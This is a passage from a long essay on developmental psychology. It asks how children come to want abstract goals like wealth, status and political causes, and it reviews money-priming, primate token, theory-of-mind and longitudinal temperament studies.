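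Findings differ on whether young children favour richer or poorer recipients when they share. *Group Norms Influence Children’s Expectations About Status Based on Wealth and Popularity* cites a study in which four- and five-year-olds wanted to be friends with the child who had more, but gave more toys to the one who had less. King and colleagues cite another in which five- and six-year-olds gave more to richer recipients. By nine to twelve, children like richer and poorer groups about equally.

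Chaplin and John found that children put more material things on their collages at twelve or thirteen than at other ages, after the preference for rich people had faded. This timing makes it doubtful that liking rich people turns into wanting to be rich. Older children may have learned not to admit to the preference, but the experiments with younger children don't show that those children want wealth for themselves.

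### Coins, mazes and stickers

*Money Cues Increase Agency and Decrease Prosociality Among Children* (Gasiorowska, Chaplin and colleagues, 2016) reports that just handling money changes how preschoolers behave. In five experiments, 476 Polish children aged 3 to 6 sorted either money or other objects, such as buttons. Then, in another room, an experimenter who didn't know what they had sorted gave them a task.

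| Task | Age | Number of children | After sorting money | After sorting other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a maze | 4–6 | 68 | 21.9% finished | 2.8% finished |
| Working on a jigsaw that was too hard | 4–5 | 90 | 200 seconds | 143 seconds |
| Fetching red crayons for the experimenter | 4–6 | 129 | 14.7 crayons | 22.9 crayons |
| Fetching red crayons for the experimenter | 3 | 64 | 5.7 crayons | 9.5 crayons |
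| Giving stickers to other children | 3–6 | 125 | 22.6% given away | 48.7% after buttons, 43.3% after sweets |

The percentages for the maze are based on small numbers of children. Seven of 32 finished it after sorting coins, and 1 of 36 after sorting buttons. In the sticker experiment, children could first take up to six stickers for themselves. Those who had sorted money took about five on average, and the others took fewer than four.

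Gasiorowska and colleagues conclude that money puts young children into a "market mode", in which people work hard and look after their own interests. They argue that children grasp this mode before they understand money. In the first crayon experiment, about half of the children failed both questions about what coins and notes are worth, but handling money affected them in much the same way as it affected the other children. If this is right, money is tied to a pattern of motivation before the child has the concept, which would be evidence against the concept-gated account.

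The method comes from research on money priming in adults, in which psychologists remind people of money and measure whether they work harder or help less. That research has a poor record. *The Effect of Money Priming on Self-Focus in the Imitation-Inhibition Task* cites three papers from 2014 to 2016 that reported failed replications, and a meta-analysis suggesting that selective reporting may have biased the original findings. Replication Index's *Junk Studies Pollute the Literature* (2024) criticizes researchers for still citing money priming after a decade of failed replications.

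*A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* combined 246 experiments and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, and signs that positive results were more likely to be published. Results were positive in 62% of the ordinary studies but only 11% of the preregistered ones, in which researchers commit to their hypothesis and analysis in advance and so have less room to pick out the results that worked.

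The result with children could still be right despite the failures with adults. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* found the largest effects in laboratory experiments that measured behaviour after people had handled money, as the Polish children did. Handling money may have a stronger effect than seeing a picture of it, or these experiments may have been especially prone to bias. The difference in the first crayon experiment was 1.24 standard deviations, four times the average effect in adults. That is surprisingly large for a few minutes of sorting coins, especially since most of the children didn't know what the coins were worth.

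Gasiorowska and colleagues repeated their findings themselves, using a different preschool each time. In research on social priming, which includes money priming, a review found that 12 of 18 replications succeeded when an original author took part, but none of 52 did when the team was independent. A large preregistered replication by an independent team would therefore be better evidence than the five experiments together. Without one, the maze and sticker results should be treated as weak evidence for any account.

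### How an adult can supply the motive

Even if handling coins does change what children do, "market mode" is an adult's description of the change. If the children who sorted coins had given up on the maze sooner, the researchers could have said that market mode makes people weigh effort against reward, and that the children had decided the maze wasn't worth it. When an explanation would fit either result, the adults watching may have supplied the motive themselves.

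The crayon result may have a more ordinary explanation. The experimenter asked the children to pick out red crayons just after the comparison groups had sorted buttons or paper by colour. The children who sorted money had been looking at denominations instead. They may have fetched fewer crayons because they had less practice with colours, not because they were less willing to help. This wouldn't explain the sticker result.

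A good experiment rules out simpler wants that would produce the same act. If children in the sticker experiment had kept more stickers only because they had been handling something desirable, sorting sweets would have had the same effect, and it didn't. In Sheskin's experiment, the child has to give up a token, which rules out a simple wish for more tokens. The experiment on stealing does not rule out the fear that the other child will tell.

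### Gradual growth or a constant motive

The experiments on status give some support to the constant-motive account, because many five-year-olds will give something up to be ahead, years before they could want popularity or a prestigious job as such. But the motive would have to be constant from about age five, not from birth, because neither infants' expectations about who yields nor toddlers' choice of winners shows that the child wants to win.

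The gradual account can explain the five-year-olds too. Being ahead may be a childhood proxy that has gained its value from years of praise and prizes. The gradual account fits better for wealth, because wanting cookies is enough to explain why an infant reaches for the container from the person with more cookies.

An experimenter could test the two accounts of status by letting the same children give up tokens to be ahead in several contests, including a newly invented one, such as having the most green beads in a jar. If the constant-motive account is right, a child who gives up tokens to be ahead in one contest should tend to do so in the others, including the bead contest. If the gradual account is right, she should give them up mainly in the kinds of contest that have brought her rewards before. The bead contest would need to be unlike any game she had won, because otherwise she might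 be expecting the usual praise.

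## Experiments that add a token, a concept or a skill

Suppose Ruth learns at seven how a shop makes a profit, and at eight she wants to own a shop. The lesson may have given her the ambition, or she may have paid attention because she already liked the idea of owning one. An experimenter can separate these possibilities by deciding which children get the lesson. South Carolina Public Radio (2015) makes a similar point about how children come to lie, noting that one ability doesn't necessarily cause another just because it usually appears first or because the same children tend to have both.

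Researchers have given animals tokens to exchange for food, taught children economic concepts, and trained them to reason about what other people believe. The animal experiments are useful because a laboratory chimpanzee has never seen a poker chip before, so the experimenter knows everything the chip has led to, which nobody knows about Ruth's coins.

### Chimpanzees that worked for chips

In the 1930s, John Wolfe at Yale taught six young chimpanzees to put white poker chips into a vending machine that delivered one grape for each chip. According to Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), the chimpanzees at first found the chips less interesting than toys. Once they could exchange chips for grapes, they stole chips from one another.

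Wolfe then gave them a machine that released a grape each time they lifted its heavy handle, and later loaded it with chips instead. Natural History reports that they worked as readily for chips as for grapes. But *Evolutionary origins of money categorization and exchange* (De Petrillo, Caroli and colleagues, 2019) reports that three chimpanzees did about as well for tokens as for food, and a fourth did better for food.

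Some of the chimpanzees also saved their chips. Velt worked hard if he could spend each chip at once, but stopped when he had to hold his chips for an hour first. Moos and Bimba kept working for chips that they couldn't spend until the next day, and Moos once earned 185 in ten minutes.

The chimpanzees' interest in the chips depended on what the chips bought. Wolfe scattered brass slugs among the white chips. The slugs fitted the slot but produced no grapes. At first the chimpanzees grabbed both. Within a few days they left the brass on the floor and wouldn't lift the handle to earn it. Later, a blue chip bought two grapes, a red one bought a drink of water, and a yellow one bought a ride home on the experimenter's back. Thirsty chimpanzees passed over the white and blue chips to get red ones. When Wolfe put a white rat on the floor, a chimpanzee called Bula ran for a yellow chip.

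Learning from reward explains why a chip that leads to grapes becomes valuable. Whether it also explains the red chips is less clear, because a running average of past rewards gives a chip the same value whether or not the animal is thirsty. The chimpanzees may have learned separate values for thirsty and ordinary days, or they may have known that a red chip would get them water and wanted one when they were thirsty.

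Moos also worked less when he already had chips. When he started with none, he almost always lifted the handle at least 100 times in ten minutes, but when Wolfe gave him 30 chips first, he lifted it 13 times. Wolfe concluded that a chimpanzee with savings is less inclined to earn more. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Moos started with none he kept working past 43 chips, the total he ended with when he was given 30. Perhaps he preferred playing with the chips he had been given, or expected to get more for free. Either way, he doesn't seem to have been trying to own as many chips as possible.

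### When a token stops working

Allport's miser keeps hoarding money after he no longer needs it. To test whether an animal would do the same, an experimenter has to take a token that the animal could exchange for food and make it worthless. Wolfe's brass slugs had never been exchangeable for anything, so they can't be used to test this.

De Petrillo and colleagues made a token worthless to six adult capuchin monkeys. In earlier studies, each monkey had exchanged this token for a piece of peanut. The researchers kept asking for it but stopped giving food in return, until the monkey handed none over in three consecutive sessions. They then scattered 40 objects on the floor, ten each of the worthless token, a familiar token that still earned food, a new token that earned food and a new object that had never earned any. Over ten sessions, the monkeys handed over far more of the two tokens that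 earned food than of the other objects. They treated the new token much like the familiar one, and handed over the worthless token no more often than the new object.

The monkeys stopped offering a token once it no longer worked, even after years of trading tokens for peanuts. But they might still have wanted to own the old tokens, just as a miser wants to keep money rather than spend it. A better test of functional autonomy would be whether they would work to get the old tokens back.

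One capuchin, Trader, did go on trading without profit. At the San Diego zoo, he used to offer visitors straw and stones in return for peanuts. A psychologist bought him and taught him to exchange chips of different colours for different foods. Trader sometimes handed in green chips, which got him bread he wouldn't eat, and yellow chips, which got him nothing. He usually did this just after eating a lot of his favourite food. *Natural History* suggests that he liked making a deal. He may instead have had a strong habit or liked the psychologist's attention.

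### From single chips to sums

A chimpanzee can want poker chips without having a concept of money, let alone wealth. In *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations*, Beran and Parrish (2021) argue that using currency requires knowing how much different tokens are worth, expecting them to keep their value, saving them, and spending them in new places and with new partners.

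Apes and monkeys have particular trouble adding up tokens of different values. In one experiment, ten capuchins learned that one type of token bought one piece of food and another type bought three. They then chose between a single three-piece token and up to five one-piece tokens. Four usually got as much food as they could. Another four preferred the three-piece token even to four or five one-piece tokens. The last two preferred the larger number of tokens even when it bought less, the same mistake made by preschoolers who think a hundred pennies are worth more than a dollar. In another study, chimpanzees chose the most valuable colour of plastic egg over three or four less valuable eggs, regardless of which set held more food.

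These animals could want each type of token, but few could want the larger total, as someone who wants wealth must. The experiments therefore support the gradual account of how an individual comes to want a coin, but don't show how that desire could spread to wealth.

An adult can tell a child, but not a chimpanzee, what a token will buy. Even so, young children seem to find tokens harder to deal with than food. Beran and Parrish describe a study in which capuchins and preschoolers chose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Both were less likely to choose the larger reward when tokens represented the food than when the food was in front of them. If Ruth had been saving coins at four to buy more later, she might have found waiting harder than if the choice had been between sweets.

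A learner who works for tokens may be working for the things the tokens buy. According to *Comparing the Reinforcing Efficacy of Tokens and Primary Reinforcers* (2020), earlier studies had found that tokens and the rewards behind them had similar effects. But those studies had included the rewards in the token tests, so nobody could tell whether people were working for the tokens or the rewards. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* describes a 2023 study that compared tokens that had bought rewards, tokens that had not, and the rewards themselves. The researchers kept raising the amount of work needed for each token or reward to see how much participants would do. Tokens that had bought rewards could motivate people, but less consistently than the rewards did.

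Teachers and clinicians also use tokens to encourage other behaviour, such as finishing schoolwork or staying off drugs. Thrailkill (2013), in *Token reinforcement and resistance to change*, notes that such programmes work well while they last. In one trial with people dependent on cocaine, 58.6% of those who could earn vouchers were abstinent after a year of treatment, compared with 25.7% of those who had standard counselling. But Thrailkill also notes that the gains commonly fade when the programmes end, which suggests that means don't readily turn into ends. If they did, a child who earned gold stars for reading would often come to value reading and continue without the stars.

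This counts against a simple version of functional autonomy, but less against Allport's version, since he thought that only some activities become ends. What the tokens reward also matters. A child who earns stars for reading might discover a book she loves, and would then have a reason to read that depends little on the stars.

### Money as a tool and as a drug

Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, begin by asking why people want money so much. Humans share hunger and sexual desire with other animals, and both help them survive and reproduce. Money has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for people to have evolved an instinct for it. Yet people who grew up without money quickly start using it when they move to a society that has it.

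According to Tool Theory, people want money only for what they can do with it, as a carpenter wants a screwdriver. If Ruth wants coins to buy sweets, a bicycle or her classmates' admiration, she is using money as a tool, and she should stop wanting it if it can no longer get her these things. Wolfe's chimpanzees mostly fit this theory, since they ignored brass slugs and chose red chips when they were thirsty.

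The other possibility is Drug Theory, in which money sets off an older motive without delivering what that motive evolved to obtain. Lea and Webley start with simpler cases. Nicotine acts on receptors in the brain that evolved for the body's own chemicals. Saccharin tastes sweet but doesn't nourish. A male grayling butterfly will chase a cardboard disc as if it were a female. An erotic story can arouse a reader through the meaning of its words, though they look nothing like a body. Lea and Webley think that money works like the story and call it a cognitive drug. They propose that it draws mainly on two motives, the instincts for trading favours and for playing with objects.

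This is a kind of constant-motive account, but concepts matter in it because a cognitive drug affects only people who understand it. At four, Ruth could enjoy her coins as toys without understanding money, but she could not get the satisfaction of a good bargain from a bank transfer until she knew what a bank transfer was. Her coin tin would then be a childhood proxy, because the same instinct for play would explain both her interest in the tin and part of her adult interest in money.

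The line between Tool Theory and Drug Theory is less clear than their names suggest. Skinner held that money becomes rewarding by being paired with many different rewards. Lea and Webley class this account as a Drug Theory because it doesn't require people to understand what money leads to, but they say a cognitive psychologist would see the same learning as a Tool Theory. They also class functional autonomy as a Drug Theory, and Piagetian research on children's grasp of money as a Tool Theory. As evidence for Drug Theory, they cite brain-imaging research in which immediate credits for an online bookshop activated areas linked to immediate pleasure, even though the books took days to arrive. But Skinner's theory predicts this too, if people have often enjoyed the things they bought with money or credits.

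Lea and Webley concede that, with enough ingenuity, someone could stretch either metaphor to cover everything people do with money. Several critics, in comments published with the article, complained that the drug metaphor therefore had no empirical content. Lea and Webley replied that researchers could test it, in some cases with experiments the critics had suggested. They also denied that conditioned reinforcement was an adequate alternative to their theory, which is slightly awkward because they had counted Skinner's version of conditioned reinforcement as an example of Drug Theory.

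The largest group of critics proposed other instincts that money might appeal to. Lea and Webley preferred trading and play, but accepted that others might be involved. Allowing more instincts makes the theory much less informative about children. If money can appeal to any of a dozen instincts, we can't infer from Ruth's love of money at twenty what she must have wanted at four.

Another critic doubted that money is a powerful motivator and thought it was more like decent working conditions, which people resent lacking but don't strive for once they have them. A moral philosopher objected that the theory can't account for people who care about money for reasons other than its uses but aren't under an illusion. Someone may refuse to sell a family ring at any price because selling it would express the wrong attitude to her grandmother, and she is neither using money as a tool nor behaving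 like an addict.

Money may also be valuable to people because of what it symbolises. If a bank balance symbolises independence to Ruth, she may come to value the balance because she values independence, even if she never spends it. This could explain how someone comes to want a number on a screen. But Ruth must already have a concept of independence, so this explains one abstract goal in terms of another.

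### Lessons in economics and patience

Teaching children about money would be a more direct test of the concept-gated account than giving them tokens. Berti and her colleagues have taught children some economic ideas early. Third-graders learned about profit in shops, for example, but didn't apply the idea to a factory. In 1998 Berti and Maria Grazia Monaci reported that third-graders could also learn about banking from a long course of lessons, several years before most children understand it.

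These studies aimed to change what children knew, and none seems to have measured whether the children who learned about profit became keener to make one. A finding of no change would have been hard to interpret, because the failure with factories suggests that the children may have learned only a rule about shops.

In 2018 the economists Sule Alan and Seda Ertac published a randomised trial in Turkish primary schools, where teachers gave some classes a course in which children practised imagining their future selves. Afterwards these children were more willing to wait for a larger real reward instead of taking a smaller one sooner. The difference was still there almost three years later, and the children were also less likely to get a low grade for behaviour.

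This is strong evidence that lessons can change how children pursue what they want, and the effect lasted far longer than the effects of most token programmes. But the children didn't need a new goal to become more patient. Ruth already wants the bicycle at eight, and picturing herself riding it next summer may make it easier for her not to spend her money on sweets. In the reward rule, this would be an increase in γ, the weight she gives to a reward she has to wait for.

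Imagining the future could still matter a great deal for abstract goals. The rewards of a career come years after the work begins, so a child who can't care about her life at thirty has little reason to want one. Children may need to imagine the future to adopt many such goals, but doing so may not determine which ones they adopt. To find out whether the Turkish lessons produced new ambitions, a researcher would have to ask the children what they wanted for their future selves and compare their answers with those of children who had not had the lessons.

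### Learning to lie for a sticker

Most three-year-olds are bad at lying, partly because they don't understand that someone else can believe something false. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others believe and want "theory of mind". In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested whether acquiring theory of mind makes children lie.

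They used a hide-and-seek game. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* describes a similar game, in which a child hides a sticker in one of two cups while an adult covers his eyes. The adult then asks where it is. If the adult looks in the wrong cup, the child keeps the sticker, so a child who tells the truth loses it.

Ding and colleagues chose three-year-olds who had not been able to lie and randomly assigned some to learn about mental states, including false beliefs, and others to learn about physical concepts. The children who had learned about mental states began to deceive the adult consistently, and were still more likely than the others to do so over a month later. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* that Ding's team tested the children on six consecutive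 days after the training. Both groups lied more as the days went by, but the group that had learned about mental states continued to lie more than the other. So some children in the other group probably worked out that they were losing stickers because they told the truth.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* reports that Ding and colleagues argue the children had not just memorised their lessons, because they used what they had learned to solve a problem in a social situation. The review *Deceptive behaviour in autism* includes a study in which false-belief training also improved autistic children's and adolescents' performance in a deception game.

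The training gave the children a new means, but the goal it served was probably an old one. The fact that they learned a concept and then did something they had never done before is therefore not clear support for the concept-gated account. Three-year-olds like stickers, and these children presumably wanted to keep theirs even when they were still pointing to the right cup. They didn't know that they could keep a sticker by making the adult believe something false. Similarly, when Ruth learned what a savings account was, she wanted one as a means of getting the bicycle.

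The training could also have led some children to enjoy fooling people. An experimenter could check this by changing the rules so that a child keeps the sticker only if the adult finds it. A child who lies to get stickers should go back to telling the truth, whereas one who enjoys fooling adults might keep lying and lose the stickers. Without a test like this, the desire for stickers is the simpler explanation.

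Gao and colleagues did a similar experiment with polite lies. They gave 9- and 10-year-olds in Shaoxing, China, a disappointing present and selected 66 who didn't pretend to like it. Half had four weekly lessons about what characters in stories believed and intended, and the others had lessons about physical events. Two weeks after the lessons, those who had learned about beliefs and intentions were more likely to tell a polite lie about a disappointing present. In another study that Gao and colleagues cite, training children to feel more empathy didn't lead to more polite lies. These results suggest that the children already cared about the giver's feelings but needed to better understand how to protect them.

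The difference between Gao's groups had disappeared six months later. The other children may have caught up, or the lessons may have improved children's attention to the question without giving them a lasting new concept. Each group also had its own teacher and took all its lessons together, so one teacher may have made politeness seem more important.

### Testing whether a concept creates a goal

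An experimenter could use Ding's design to test the concept-gated account directly by teaching children a concept that an abstract goal requires, then measuring whether they want what the concept refers to for its own sake. Profit would be a good choice, since many seven-year-olds don't understand it and Berti's work suggests how to teach it.

Suppose a hundred such children each run a toy stall. A coin toss decides whether each child learns how shops make a profit or how they keep food cold, and both lessons use the same toys and the same amount of praise. Another experimenter, who doesn't know which lesson the child had, then asks about an unfamiliar case, such as a ferry, to see whether the child understands profit. Finally, the child can give up some of her own stickers to increase the stall's profit. The profit buys nothing, and nobody else will learn how much she made. The most profitable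 choice also leaves her with a smaller pile of coins, so a child who merely likes coins would choose differently.

If only the children who understood profit gave up stickers for it, the concept may have changed what they wanted, or they may just have been trying to do what the lesson seemed to recommend. To check, the experimenter could also let every child give up stickers to keep the stall's food cold. If the children who had learned about refrigeration did so, the lessons were probably directing the children's attention or showing them what adults approve of.

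The experimenter would also need to know what the children wanted beforehand. If the constant-motive account is right, the children who gave up most for profit should be those who had earlier given up tokens to be ahead of another child. If the gradual account is right, they should be those who already loved coins or playing shop, and their interest in profit should grow over the following weeks. If neither earlier interest predicted how much children gave up for profit, that would be the best evidence so far for the concept-gated account.

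Nobody seems to have done this experiment. A negative result would be hard to interpret unless the researchers tested the children again months later, because a child may need time to see how a new idea applies to her own life.

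## Studies that follow the same people from childhood to adulthood

If Ruth's wish to be rich grew out of hoarding coins in her tin, then children who hoard coins at four should tend to care more about wealth at thirty than other children do. Nobody seems to have tested this, which would require measuring how much four-year-olds want coins and then waiting 26 years. The longest studies of this kind are about politics. They test whether being fearful, restless or badly behaved as a child predicts a person's political views as an adult.

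The psychologist John Jost and colleagues argue that people hold conservative views partly because these views help them cope with fear and uncertainty. Applied to children, this is a constant-motive account. For example, at four, Ruth is afraid of the dark and wants the landing light left on. At thirty, if she is still easily frightened, she votes for a party that promises order. She wants safety at both ages, and voting is a new way for her to seek it.

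### Two nursery schools in Berkeley

Jack and Jeanne Block's *Nursery School Personality and Political Orientation Two Decades Later* (2006) followed 95 children from Berkeley, California. Three teachers rated each child at age three, after seeing the child every day for seven months. Three different teachers at a second nursery school rated each child again at age four. The children whose teachers had found them fearful, anxious and rigid tended to be more conservative at 23. According to a press account quoted in Reason's *The Cat in the Cradle Doesn't Fall Far From the Tree*, self-reliance in nursery school correlated at 0.27 with being liberal as an adult.

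A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variance (the differences between people) in one measure that the other predicts. A correlation of 0.27 therefore accounts for about 7% of the variance, and one of 0.2 accounts for 4%. Suppose that fearfulness at four has a correlation of 0.2 with conservatism at thirty, and that Ruth was in the more fearful half of her nursery class. If both traits follow a bell curve, the chance that she ends up in the more conservative half is about 56%, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

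The Blocks analysed the 49 women and 46 men separately. In a group of that size, an observed correlation of 0.27 is compatible with a true correlation of anywhere from about zero to 0.5.

The Blocks also acknowledged that the sample had "relatively few participants tilting toward conservatism", and *Update on the Berkeley Nursery School Study*, a blog post from 2006, argues that they had probably compared liberals with moderates rather than with conservatives. Liberal views were also the norm in Berkeley, and Reason joked that growing up right-wing there would take some independence of character. If confident, self-reliant children find it easier to fit in, those in a conservative town might grow up conservative. The Blocks could not test this because all the children came from one town.

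### One American cohort at 18 and 26

A much larger American study recruited 1,364 families in ten places, soon after their babies were born in 1991. *Developmental Antecedents of Political Ideology* (Fraley, Griffin and colleagues, 2012) followed 708 of these children to age 18. When the babies were a month old, their mothers said how far they agreed with statements such as "Children should always obey their parents". The mothers also rated their children's temperament at four and a half. At 18, the children gave their opinions on 28 topics, including abortion, censorship and the death penalty.

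In *Parenting, Temperament, and Attachment Security as Antecedents of Political Orientation*, Wegemer and Vandell (2020) asked 814 members of the same cohort, at age 26, to place themselves on a scale from very conservative to very liberal.

The table gives the results after each team adjusted for things like sex, ethnicity and family background. A figure of 0.10 means that people who were one standard deviation higher on the childhood measure tended to be a tenth of a standard deviation more conservative. (The standard deviation is a measure of how much people differ from one another.)

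| Childhood measure | Conservatism at 18 | Conservatism at 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Mother believes in strict obedience | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Fearfulness | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ability to focus attention | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| Restlessness or high activity | −0.11 | −0.06 (could be chance) |

Both teams used the same mothers' answers about the same cohort, so the agreement between the two columns is not an independent replication. If something odd about this cohort made fearful children grow up conservative, it would affect both columns. The second study does show that most of the associations lasted another eight years.

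The correlations are also small. Before any adjustment, fearfulness had a correlation of 0.08 with conservatism at age 26, so it accounted for less than 1% of the variance. Being born in Morganton, North Carolina, had a correlation of 0.23 with conservatism, which was stronger than the correlation for anything the researchers recorded about the child or the mother.

The largest figures in the table are for the mother's beliefs. A month-old baby can't have done much to make its mother strict, so her answers probably reflect what she was like already. She may have raised her child strictly, which may have led the child to value obedience. She may also have been a conservative who passed on her politics by talking about them, or through her genes. Wegemer and Vandell had no data on the parents' politics, so they couldn't distinguish these explanations. Whichever is right, the result is weak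 evidence of what the child wanted early on.

Another problem is that the opinion scale used at 18 mixes political topics with others such as modern art, jazz and horoscopes, which its designers included to measure discomfort with uncertainty (Arceneaux, Bakker and colleagues, 2025, *A critical evaluation and research agenda for the study of psychological dispositions*). A timid eighteen-year-old who dislikes strange music would score as more conservative whatever her politics. The survey at 26 avoided this by asking people directly where they stood politically, and the association with fearfulness remained.

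Wegemer and Vandell also examined how three-year-olds had behaved when their mothers left a laboratory room and came back. Children who had been very upset and hard to comfort, a pattern psychologists call anxious attachment, were about 0.2 standard deviations more conservative at 26 than children who had calmed down easily. Avoidant children, who had seemed not to care whether their mother was there, were half a standard deviation less conservative. That is by far the biggest difference in the study, but it is based on about 40 children.

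Wegemer and Vandell suggest that the avoidant children's indifference to their mothers may have become a disregard for authority and tradition. If these children had grown up conservative, a researcher could have said they had never felt safe and wanted a strong leader to protect them. In fact, Wegemer and Vandell cite experiments in which reminders of death made avoidant adults more conservative.

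Missing answers make all the results at 26 less certain. Only 652 of the 1,364 people gave an ideology, and the researchers estimated the rest statistically. When they used only the 814 people who had taken part, the figure for the mother's strictness fell from 0.14 to 0.10 in the analysis that included all the childhood measures, though the pattern was much the same. Children of strict mothers were also more likely to have dropped out.

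### Two British cohorts, analysed twice

British researchers have followed nearly everyone born in Great Britain in one week of 1958 and one week of 1970, over 17,000 people each time. *Early-Childhood Conduct Problems Predict Economic and Political Discontent in Adulthood* (Lewis, 2018) used data on more than 8,700 people from each cohort. Parents had rated how anxious, badly behaved and hyperactive their children were at age seven (1958 cohort) or five (1970 cohort). The participants reported their own political views at 33 and 30, respectively.

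Anxious children did not grow up to be more right-wing in either cohort, once Lewis adjusted for sex, intelligence and their parents' social class. Badly behaved children were more likely to become what Lewis calls discontented, meaning that they tended to favour redistributing income and to feel that people like them had no say in what the government does. The standardised coefficient for this link was 0.17 in the 1958 cohort and 0.08 in the 1970 cohort.

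Lewis's own correlations seem inconsistent with his argument that this makes bad behaviour about as good a predictor of politics as education, social class or intelligence.

| Adult attitude | Bad behaviour, 1958 cohort | Bad behaviour, 1970 cohort | Childhood intelligence, 1958 cohort | Childhood intelligence, 1970 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic conservatism | −0.09 | −0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
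| Political cynicism | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.28 | −0.16 |
| Authoritarianism | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| Racial prejudice | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.17 | −0.22 |
| Opposition to equality of the sexes | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.06 |

Intelligence has the larger correlation in every row. The comparison slightly favours intelligence, because the 1958 cohort took the intelligence test at 11, four years after their parents rated their behaviour, and a formal test is probably more reliable than a few questions to a parent. Even so, bad behaviour never accounts for much more than 1% of the variance.

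School and work accounted for between a fifth and a third of the association between bad behaviour and discontent. Badly behaved children left school with fewer qualifications and got lower-status jobs, and people in such jobs were more discontented. This is an example of the chain of consequences that Petersen describes. If Ruth gets into fights at seven, leaves school early and ends up in a badly paid job, she has good reason to want higher taxes on the rich. Her fights would have helped to cause her political views, even though her political goals would include nothing she wanted at seven.

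Fasching, Arceneaux and Bakker (2024), in *Inconsistent and very weak evidence for a direct association between childhood personality*, reached a much more negative conclusion from data on 13,822 people. They expected worried, irritable, disobedient or restless children to become more conservative, but found only very weak and inconsistent evidence of this. According to Kara-Yakoubian (2023), in *Childhood personality might not predict political ideology in adulthood, new findings suggest*, they used the 1958 and 1970 cohorts, which Lewis had also used. They preregistered their analysis of the 1970 cohort after seeing the results from the 1958 cohort.

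The two studies seem to give different answers about the same children, mainly because the researchers asked different questions. Fasching and colleagues tested whether troubled children become conservative. Lewis also found no such effect for anxiety, and the badly behaved children in his study leaned slightly to the left on economic questions. His main result was about discontent, which includes cynicism about politicians, which people on the left or the right can feel.

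The ages also differ, since Fasching and colleagues measured politics at 16, 26 and about 42 rather than in the early thirties. The statistics differ too. Lewis tested whether each association was distinguishable from zero, while Fasching and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypothesis of no link with how well they fit the hypothesis of a link. These methods can disagree in a very large sample. With 8,000 people, a correlation of 0.025 would pass the usual significance test, but a standard approximation to the Bayes factor would favour no link by about seven to one. The difference in statistics can't explain everything, because a correlation of 0.1 in a sample of that size would easily pass both tests.

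Including the Blocks' study, these five papers cover four groups of children. Arceneaux and colleagues note that the American studies found a link between childhood traits and ideology, but there was none in the British data. Perhaps fear has more to do with party politics in the United States than in Britain. Bakker told Kara-Yakoubian that he thought this unlikely, but that only a replication with exactly the same measures could settle it.

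Lewis also doubted the American results because they are about as large as the correlations between personality and politics in adults tested on a single occasion, even though temperament changes a good deal between childhood and adulthood. Suppose that fearfulness at four correlates 0.4 with fearfulness at thirty, which in turn correlates 0.15 with conservatism. If childhood fear influences politics only through adult fear, fearfulness at four should correlate 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 with conservatism at thirty. The American correlations for fear are a little higher than this, but those for the ability to focus are more than twice as high, so something else, such as doing well at school, may be responsible.

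Temperament might not influence politics through adult personality. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reports that, over ten years, changes in people's personalities were almost unrelated to changes in their political attitudes. If becoming more fearful made people more conservative, the two should have changed together. Personality and political attitudes seem instead to develop side by side from early in life, much as Petersen says suckling and feeding do in rats.

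### Leaning left and working for a cause

Even a strong link between temperament and ideology would not explain where political goals come from. Someone who ticks "liberal" on a survey at 26 has a political leaning but may never give up an evening for it. A conservative and a socialist who both campaign every weekend may have more in common in how they came to care about politics than either has with a neighbour who only votes the same way. None of these five papers measured how much people cared. In the American cohort, about a fifth of those surveyed at 26 said they didn't know their ideology or hadn't decided.

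For *Some Do Care* (1992), the psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed 23 Americans who had worked for decades on causes such as civil rights and poverty. One was Virginia Durr, a white woman who grew up in Alabama and accepted segregation as a girl. At college in Massachusetts, she learned that she would have to eat at the same table as a black student or leave. She stayed, mostly because she was enjoying college. In the 1930s she joined a campaign against the poll tax, a charge that kept many poor people from voting, because she wanted more Southern women to vote. The campaign brought her together with black activists, and over the following years she became committed to civil rights.

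Colby and Damon found that commitments often grew this way. People joined others to pursue a goal they already had, and the others gradually won them over to further goals. This resembles the gradual account, except that Durr's earlier goal was itself abstract and she adopted it as an adult. Her wish to stay at college with her friends is closer to a childhood proxy, but it hardly determined what she later fought for.

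About half of the 23 scored only in the middle range on a standard test of moral reasoning, in which people discuss dilemmas and get higher scores for arguing from general principles. A person can evidently devote her life to justice without a very sophisticated concept of it. This is a problem for a version of the concept-gated account that requires the kind of principled reasoning Adelson found in older adolescents, but not for one that requires only a rough idea of a fair society.

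Colby and Damon relied heavily on what people remembered. Adults may forget their earlier ideas, as Strauss warned, and someone who has told her life story many times may have made it sound like steady growth. The researchers also chose people because they had become committed. Many other white students must have eaten with black classmates and then gone home to live much as their parents did. Without interviewing them too, we can't know whether eating together in the college dining room made any difference.

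According to *Socialized to (Dis)trust*, a longitudinal study by Jennings found that student protesters differed from other students in various political orientations, and that the two groups' parents differed in the same ways. The protesters probably got some of their politics from home, but that doesn't explain why they protested and their parents didn't.

### Money

Tim Kasser, Richard Ryan and colleagues (1995) asked 140 eighteen-year-olds how important financial success was to them, compared with accepting themselves, having good relationships and helping their community. Those who put financial success first tended to have less nurturing mothers and to come from poorer homes.

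This fits Deci and Ryan's idea that wealth is a substitute for unmet needs. If Ruth never felt secure at home, she might hope that money would make her secure, in which case the constant-motive account would be right about her. But poverty could explain the result more simply. A mother who is short of money may have less patience, and her daughter may want to be rich because she has seen what it is like to be poor. Like Fraley's team, Kasser and colleagues measured the mother, so we can't tell from their result whether the most money-minded teenagers had been unusual four-year-olds.

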